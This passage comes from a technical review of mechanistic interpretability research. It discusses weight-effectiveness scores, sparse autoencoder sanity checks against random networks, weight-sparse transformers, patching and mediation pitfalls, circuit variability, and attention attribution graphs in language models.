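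Most of these weights cannot vary independently. For example, there are 16.8 million direct weights from each of the 4,096 possible tokens to each possible next token, but they all come from two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total.

The researchers scored each weight for effectiveness, which is how much it changes the network's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to a possible next token, the score is

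$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p(1-p)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the source's activity and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the token. Take a source with an activity of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00045, whereas a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. The smaller weight is over 200 times as effective, because it affects a token that has a real chance of coming next.

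A weight can be effective and still make predictions worse, so the researchers also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed the weight. Removing a weight to a possible next token changes the loss by

$$\Delta \mathrm{loss} = \log\bigl(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\bigr) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if that token comes next} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $sw$ is 3 and $p$ is 0.01, removing the weight raises the loss by about 3 when the weight's token comes next and lowers it by about 0.01 when another token does. The weight therefore helps if its token comes next more than about once in 300 times. The weight from "IN" to "utions", a token that never comes next, can only raise the loss, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

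Ranking by effectiveness moved "utions" down and raised "E", which completes ACETYLCHOLINE, to second place behind "T". But large weights were sometimes helpful. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights led to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

A large weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. In a feature that fires on newlines in code, the largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The direct weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens have more effect. They raise the amount of attention input the feature needs to fire, so it responds strongly only to newlines.

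To estimate how much of the network is interference, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. They found that 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. The researchers count both useless and harmful weights as interference, which makes up about half of the sample. This share is approximate because many weights' averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The harmful weights' combined effect on the loss was about a thirteenth of the helpful weights' effect, and the weights with the largest effects were all helpful.

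The researchers then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective. Its loss before removal was 3.38.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.07 means the probability the model typically gives to the correct token falls by about 7%. With 99% of the weights removed, leaving about as many as the original network has parameters, performance was much worse.

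Effectiveness is therefore a much better guide than size to which weights the network can do without. But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, in a single-layer model. About 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network. Finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which would have taken too much computation even for this model.

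The researchers doubt that a better score would produce a sparse description. They suspect the problem is the choice of units, because a computation that needs many connections between one set of units may need few between another. For example, tokens grouped by language or part of speech might follow simpler rules than individual tokens.

### Sparsity that comes from the method

A graph may have few edges because the network uses few connections or because the method removed many edges. In transcoder graphs, the sparsity penalty limits how many features fire, and pruning then removes all but about one edge in 500. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports circuits that match a full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its edges. This shows that a small part of the network can be enough for a task, but the full network may also use other parts when it performs that task.

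Sparse autoencoders give little sign of a natural level of sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the sparsity penalty and found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose. If activity consisted of a certain number of concepts at a time, one might expect accuracy to drop abruptly once the autoencoder could no longer represent them all. The paper takes the lack of an abrupt drop as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activity, but notes that confirming this would take many more experiments.

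Nobody imposed such a penalty on the neurons the Transluce team traced in Llama, but the team selected which few hundred to keep. In each case, researchers need to know how sparse a graph the same method would produce from a network that had learned nothing.

### Features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control for features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both the original and randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and they scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell where the feature fires.

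In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a version that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

A likely reason is that text is already sparse. A random network still gives the word "Copenhagen" the same starting vector each time, and it may preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to find a "Copenhagen" feature. An accurate label then describes the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

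Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either the vectors with which features read or those with which they write at random values, or let the writing vectors move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B:

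| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline with limited movement is only partly random. Its vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training could still move each one to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction.

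Their other experiment avoids this problem because they generated the activity artificially from known features. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in the activity. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A sparse description can therefore fit the activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

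Connections may distinguish trained from random networks better than features do. In a comparison inspired by Heap and colleagues' control, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how features before an MLP affect features after it, both in trained networks and in networks with random weights. It used ordinary autoencoders and ones trained with a penalty to keep these effects few. With both kinds, each feature affected fewer others in the trained network than in the random one. The penalty also increased sparsity much more in trained networks. It explains part of this sparsity, but it was the same for both networks, so the difference between them must come from what the trained network learned.

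This is the kind of comparison needed to address the dead-salmon argument, and it supports the idea that sparse connections can reflect learned structure. But it measures average sparsity, so it does not show that any particular edge is right. These studies also used autoencoders, so they do not show what a cross-layer transcoder's graph of a random network would look like.

### Training a network with few weights

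A more direct approach is to make the network itself sparse, so that a person can read its actual weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), working at OpenAI, trained such transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many dimensions of the residual stream.

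For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched a sparse model for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on code. Fixing the circuit's units at their averages instead severely damaged performance, so the units were necessary as well as sufficient.

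One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine edges. One early neuron responds to both single and double marks, and another has positive activity for double marks and negative activity for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. These parts have 41 edges in the whole network, so about a fifth of their connections serve this task. Gao and colleagues think someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about more complicated circuits, one of which has 283 edges to the rest of the network.

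That circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and chooses two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

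Gao and colleagues estimate that models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Reducing the number of non-zero weights while keeping the total number of parameters fixed made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They do not expect sparse models to reach the abilities of the most advanced models.

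### Small circuits that the network does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. The circuits looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested that they did not match what the complete models did.

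In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that makes no sense in English. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed this rule with over 95% accuracy. A circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed fewer units, about 10, but the result still shows that the search can assemble a mechanism from parts that the network does not normally use together.

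Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". All the sentences in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by following the first name or by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second. Only the first method works when both people are of the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such cases. All 77 successful searches found circuits that passed the original test, but many of these circuits almost always failed on same-gender sentences. Circuits from different random starts behaved very differently on those sentences.

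Individual units also changed meaning between a circuit and the complete model. In one circuit, a unit distinguished questions from statements, but in the complete model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

Normalisation partly explains how a small circuit can produce a confident answer from a few weak contributions. Removing most units makes the residual stream smaller, and normalisation then magnifies whatever remains. When Drori kept the full model's scaling instead, the circuits became much larger, although they did not always generalise better.

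These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on decomposing weights suggested removing many different combinations of the supposedly irrelevant units, chosen at random or to cause as much damage as possible. A circuit that works only because the effects of certain removals cancel out would fail this test.

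Drori expects attribution graphs to have less of this problem, because their pruning does not search for the subset that gives the best answers, but says someone should check.

### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

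To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it only at the other positions should lower the loss very little. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the remaining positions accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all positions. It also had to hold up reliably on ten samples of new text.

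| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple rule for when it matters. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had such a rule after sparse training. Most non-zero weights still had no short description that worked, so a network with few connections is easier to read but far from fully legible. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes when it matters.

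### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse circuits to an ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one. Small translators called bridges convert activity from one model to the other at each stage. The training rewards mixtures of the two models, joined by a bridge, for matching the dense model's predictions.

In one experiment, researchers changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. In another, they altered a unit that helps determine whether the sparse model ends a line of code with a colon. The dense model's probability of writing a colon rose, but less steeply.

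These results show that some sparse units correspond to directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model connects those directions in the same way. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a substitute, and two successful changes in a four-layer model leave the same doubt about that model's intermediate steps. The long-list mistake is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because the dense models that made it had no bridge to the sparse one. But the models could make the same mistake for different reasons, and Gao and colleagues did not trace the bracket circuit in the dense models.

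## What interventions on features establish

A large weight or a sparse graph is weak evidence that a network relies on a connection, so researchers in all three camps use interventions. The cause of the change is then known, because the researcher made it. What an intervention establishes depends on how the researcher changed the activity and which other parts of the network could change in response.

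### Removing and patching

To remove a unit, a researcher has to replace its activity with another value, usually zero, the unit's average activity, or its activity on another input. Suppose a neuron's activity is always close to 5 and later layers depend on this constant. Setting the neuron to zero may ruin the output, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing. The first result shows that the network depends on the constant, and the second shows that the neuron does not help distinguish inputs.

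Patching replaces a unit's activity with its value on another input. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "John". A second version of the sentence swaps a name so that the answer changes. Copying a unit's activity from the second version into the first tests whether the answer "John" depends on that unit. Copying in the other direction tests whether the unit is enough to restore "John".

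Cross-layer features are harder to intervene on because they write to several layers. Suppose a feature writes 1 to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the original network's layer 3 repeats what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher subtracts 1 from layer 2's output, layer 3's output also falls by 1. Subtracting another 1 there would remove the feature's effect twice. In constrained patching, Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating both layers' new outputs from the undisturbed run and holding the layers at those values. Later layers then compute normally.

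The drawback is that nothing inside the range can respond. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may weaken, but the fixed values overwrite its effect on the outputs of layers 4 and 5. Iterative patching is an alternative that recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond. However, errors build up each time the transcoder converts activity into features and back. The responses also come from the transcoder, which is the model the experiment is supposed to check.

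### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the part alone can reproduce the behaviour. It mediates the effect of an earlier part if that effect travels through it. These properties can come apart, as in an invented network with an early feature A, a main path M and a backup N:

$$M = A, \qquad N = \mathrm{ReLU}(A - M), \qquad \mathrm{output} = M + N$$

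The backup stays silent as long as the main path works. With A at 1, interventions give these results:

| Change | M | N | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove M, hold N at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the undisturbed run, the output comes entirely from M. Removing M doesn't change the output, because N then produces it instead, so a test of necessity misses the real cause. With A at 0, setting either M or N to 1 produces an output of 1, so N passes a test of sufficiency even though it contributed nothing to the original output.

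A mediation test finds the right path only if the researcher holds N at its original value, so fixing other parts of a network is not always a mistake. Holding N fixed shows what M contributed on this run, while letting N change shows what the network would do without M. Researchers who make a causal claim should state which of these they mean.

Language models do compensate in this way. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed important attention heads, other heads contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect (cited in Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). Other researchers have found backup heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary.

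Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a requirement, since several mechanisms may act together without any one being indispensable. This is reasonable, but it means that when removing a feature has no effect, researchers also have to remove the suspected backup to find out whether the graph is wrong.

### How a wrong graph can pass

Direct connections rarely fail intervention tests. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions that changed source features and measured the inputs of the features they connect to. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge in nearly every case. This confirms that the edge weights are informative, but each intervention tested only one edge, so the result provides little evidence about chains of several steps.

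Longer paths are harder to predict, and Ameisen and colleagues list several choices in their experiments that make the tests of these paths less strict. For example, they change whole groups of features at once. Suppose a graph shows feature X driving feature B, while in the original network another feature, Y, drives B. If X and Y are in the same group, suppressing the group weakens B and appears to confirm the incorrect edge from X to B. Changing one feature at a time would expose the error, but single features often have effects too small to interpret.

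Another problem is that interventions often reverse a feature's activity instead of setting it to zero. Suppose feature B has an input of 3, of which feature A supplies 1, and B fires above 1.5. Setting A to zero leaves B with an input of 2, so B still fires, but reversing A lowers the input to 1 and B stops firing. A researcher who tried only the reversal might wrongly conclude that B needs A. Reversal also adds a vector that the feature never writes in normal use, which may disturb unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues think they need such strong changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. That may be true, but they could also need them because the graph shows the wrong mechanism.

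They also try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. If an irrelevant group had a 5% chance of producing a convincing effect at any one layer, the chance of at least one such effect in 17 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. The actual chance is lower because results at neighbouring layers are related, but picking the best range still biases the result in the graph's favour.

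A sweep over layers can be a useful test if the graph predicts how the effect will change across the sweep. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. The effect should therefore level off before layer 13 as the patched range is extended, then shrink as the fixed values begin to block the later steps.

Finally, attention stays fixed in these experiments. Suppose a name appears twice in a prompt, and a head copies it from the first mention. If a researcher suppressed the name's features there, the head might normally switch to the second mention and copy the name from there. With attention fixed, the head keeps reading from the first mention, and the model gets the answer wrong. This result shows that the model used the first mention on this run, but not that it needs the first mention to answer correctly.

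### Comparing with random features

Putting a meaningless group of features through the same procedure makes many of these problems less serious. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this with a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. They grouped features automatically by their responses to a few related prompts. They then tried to turn one answer into another, for example by suppressing one state's features and activating another's, while leaving attention free to change.

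Each swap was paired with a change to the same number of random features in each layer. These features came from outside all groups related to the concepts. A swap counted as a success if the model's continuation contained the start of the intended answer.

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
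| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Changing this many features is not enough to produce the intended answer, even when the features are influential. When Birardi and Paulo instead changed the features with the most influence in the graph, matching their total influence to that of the labelled groups, 4.2% of the capital swaps and 4.4% of the author swaps succeeded.

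In three of the four sets of questions, however, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. This supports the view that a predicted new answer, such as "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment, is much better evidence for a graph than the loss of the original answer.

These success rates, however, are higher than a researcher would get by choosing one setting in advance. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, so 72.8% is the share of swaps for which at least one setting succeeded. They ran a similar search over strengths for the random features, but with three random sets instead of seven combinations. That difference is much too small to explain the gap in the capital swaps.

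Even when interventions on a group of features succeed, the group's label can also be too specific. In one failed swap, the researchers tried to make the model name Topeka, the capital of Kansas, but it named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas. They conclude that the features seem to represent cities in Kansas rather than its capital.

### Patches that open unused paths

Even a patch that produces exactly the predicted answer can do so through a path that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues, who raised this problem, demonstrated it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network that has three hidden neurons. With simple weights, its computation is

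$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected but always silent, or dormant. The third does all the work. Now run the network on an input of 1 and patch in activity from an input of 3:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
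| Input 1, with $h_3$ patched | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with a mixed direction patched | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The mixed direction points halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two inputs differ by 2 in $h_1$ and by 0 in $h_2$, and patching along this direction adds 1 to each. The change in $h_1$ has no effect, but $h_2$ now contributes 2 to the output. The patch works as well as patching $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ affects the output in normal use.

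Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching only what remains. In this example, only $h_2$ remains. It is 0 on both inputs, so the effect disappears, which shows that the original result was an illusion. Another check is to compare how much the connected and disconnected parts vary across normal inputs.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a similar result in a language model, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activity increased it by 8%. It is a warning sign when patching part of a layer's activity has a far larger effect than patching all of it. Checking the patch's size would not reveal the problem, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two runs.

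In their published reply, Wu and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful. These effects may be enough for controlling a model, but an edge in a circuit graph is a claim about what the model normally uses.

Transcoder features are less exposed to this problem in one respect, because transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, not to find directions with a large effect on the answer. But researchers often turn on features that were inactive on the prompt, at several times their usual strength, which could also activate a dormant path.

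### Passing the standard tests

Researchers who search for circuits automatically have developed their own checks. Khadka trained a system to remove edges from a graph of GPT-2 small, whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. The score for faithfulness is

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is the divergence after cutting every edge. If cutting everything gives a divergence of 5 and the circuit's is 0.5, the circuit scores 0.9.

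The system found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, out of about 32,000, for seven behaviours it had not seen in training. Removing a circuit almost eliminated the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size could not reproduce it. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the system recovered 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named. The agreement is useful, but the earlier studies also relied on interventions and may share some of the same limitations.

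The ranking of search methods also depends on the task. A version of EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, has the best average results on the MIB benchmark. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on a copying task, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models they tested. Circuits from ACDC, a slower method that removes edges step by step and measures the effect, kept 79 to 99%.

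### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit can pass these tests without being unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences of random words in which a short passage appears twice. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should continue with D. The rule is always the same, but the researchers varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed set, with three independent samples of each. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each model on each sample.

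The circuits for copying rare and common words differed, but most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined edges, and two from the same band shared 38%. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

The researchers then tested whether the differences between the circuits mattered. They started with a core of edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets and added the edges found for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on words from that set and by 0.733 on words from the others, so the supposedly specialised edges were 97% as useful for the other sets. A larger core of edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the missing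 accuracy in all models except the smallest.

Copying the internal activity at the final position from a sequence in one frequency band into a sequence in another made the four larger models give the first sequence's answer at least 94% of the time. The circuits' shared core included heads that attend to the previous token and heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it, a mechanism already known from other studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of one underlying computation.

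Small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token, served as a check that the tests could detect two mechanisms. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. Separate removal experiments confirmed that the rules used different components in six of the models. In those six models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

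The way researchers remove edges can also change the result. The rare-word and common-word circuits kept a small advantage on their own words when the removed edges received activity from another input, but the advantage disappeared when that activity was set to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage came from the removal method. However, zeroing also brought the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits close to chance, which weakens this evidence because it left little accuracy to compare.

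What counts as part of the circuit matters even more. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. This more lenient test raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, mostly by including edges that the search had rejected.

"One mechanism" may still be too strong a description. A network could have several complete routes for copying, and a search might find a different one each time. The researchers say their results are consistent with this but do not establish it. They also worked with whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they could not detect differences between features inside a component. Circuits also sometimes vary because the network processes inputs differently. Franco and colleagues found that different wordings of the John and Mary task can send different signals through the same attention head.

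An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and different graphs for two prompts may not mean that the model uses different mechanisms. A researcher who thinks the mechanisms differ should test whether the features from each graph also matter on the other prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of transcoder features vary in the same way.

### An intervention that all three positions could accept

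An experiment on the Dallas prompt could avoid most of these problems. It would test whether the city affects the answer through an intermediate step that represents the state, or whether "Dallas" leads directly to "Austin" and activates "Texas" as a side effect.

The researchers would use a graph of either features or neurons to locate the state step, but would intervene on the network's own neurons. They would run the Dallas prompt with those neurons set to their values from the Oakland prompt. Because the network produces these values itself, the researchers would not have to tune the strength of the intervention. They would choose the neurons and layers using one set of cities, then use the same ones on a new set.

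Let $Y(c, s)$ be the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento" when the prompt names city $c$ and the state neurons have their values from city $s$. With D for Dallas and O for Oakland, the total effect of changing the city splits into two parts:

$$Y(D,D) - Y(O,O) = \underbrace{Y(D,D) - Y(D,O)}_{\text{through the state step}} + \underbrace{Y(D,O) - Y(O,O)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

Suppose $Y(D,D)$ is 4 and $Y(O,O)$ is −4. If the whole effect goes through the state neurons, $Y(D,O)$ should be −4. If "Texas" is only a side effect, it should stay at 4. A result of −2 would mean that 6 of the 8 units, or 75%, go through the state neurons and the rest through other routes. The reverse swap, with Texas values on the Oakland prompt, should then give 2. A different value would suggest that the routes interact or compensate for each other.

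The researchers would write down the predictions of both accounts before running the experiment. They would run the test with attention free to respond, then repeat it with attention fixed to see how much the result depends on attention. As a control, they would intervene on random neurons, matched by layer and by the size of the change they cause, to see what any disturbance does. Patching the layers' entire MLP activity would help reveal dormant paths, and holding suspected backups at their original values would help reveal compensation.

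People who trace substitute models could accept this experiment because it tests a path of several steps, where their graphs could be wrong. Those who trace neurons could accept it because the change does not pass through a transcoder. People who doubt causal claims would get stated assumptions and a rival account that predicts a different number. If several sets of neurons gave the same 75%, the researchers could conclude that the model uses a state step on these prompts, but not that they had found the only circuit for it.

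## What the graphs leave out, and whether a partial account is enough

Researchers can test the Texas step in the Dallas prompt because it appears in the graph, but a graph that omits the step that matters gives them no such starting point. Transcoder graphs leave out why attention heads attend to particular positions, the sources of activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and features that other features have switched off. Ameisen and colleagues published an example of each gap when they introduced the method, and researchers have since partly filled the attention gap.

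### Why the model looked there

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another. The likely reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text, but the graph cannot show this because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Older methods could explain this kind of copying in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here.

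The omission is worse when most of the task is choosing where to look. Asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Researchers searching by hand found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter.

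### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a repair. An attention head gives every earlier position a score and then converts the scores into attention weights. Each score depends on the residual stream at two places: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which may supply it. Leaving aside details such as position, the score is

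$$\mathrm{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. Sparse autoencoders can write each stream vector as a sum of features plus a remainder $r$, which holds a constant bias and the autoencoder's error:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j b_j v_j + r_k$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms containing } r_q \text{ or } r_k$$

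Suppose a "need a multiple-choice answer" feature has an activity of 2 at the end of the prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has an activity of 1.5 on the 1945 option. If the head's matrix gives this pair a weight of 1, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the score for 1945. If the other two options score 0, the 1945 option gets $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or 91%, of the attention the three share.

The terms explain a position's score but not the whole attention pattern, because each position's share of attention also depends on the other positions' scores. If the two wrong options also scored 3, the share for 1945 would fall to a third without any change in its own terms. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out the important negative terms. The lists are also long. With 100 active features at each position, one head has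 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions.

To use these scores in a graph, researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. Take two transcoder features ten layers apart in a model with 20 heads per layer. At each layer the signal can go through one of the heads or bypass them all, so there are 21¹⁰ possible routes, or about 17 trillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using autoencoder features at every layer, so that an edge crosses only one layer. A head $h$ then contributes

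$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

to the edge from source $s$ to target $t$. The matrices $O_h V_h$ determine what the head moves, and the last factor is the attention that the target's position pays to the source's.

This repair loses some of what transcoders provided. With autoencoder features, the MLP's nonlinear neurons again lie between one feature and the next, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied. Edges through an MLP are also now gradient-based estimates, so there is no longer a substitute model in which every edge is exactly causal.

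The team had tried to keep a substitute model by replacing attention as well. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, describes one attempt, the multi-token transcoder, in which each feature has its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. But the transcoder's errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

### What the repaired graphs found

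On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two stages. At "Sally", some heads match "first name" features on the query side with "title before a name" features on the key side, and copy over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally".

To test this, the researchers chose the heads that carried most of the effect, between 3 and 10% of all heads. They removed only the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the input to these heads at "Sally". Haiku stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same result by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending.

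On the World War II question, the attention heads responded to "correct answer" features on the key side, and more strongly when the query side indicated that the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The team tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the 1945 option and adding them to a wrong one, and reports that the experiments support the mechanism. The team could not establish how those features become active on 1945. Features for the year and for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide what passes between the tokens. The repair therefore explains how the model chooses the option, but not how it identifies that option as correct.

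Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red, but the team found no clear evidence that it recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it does not. A graph that adds up all heads would not show this difference.

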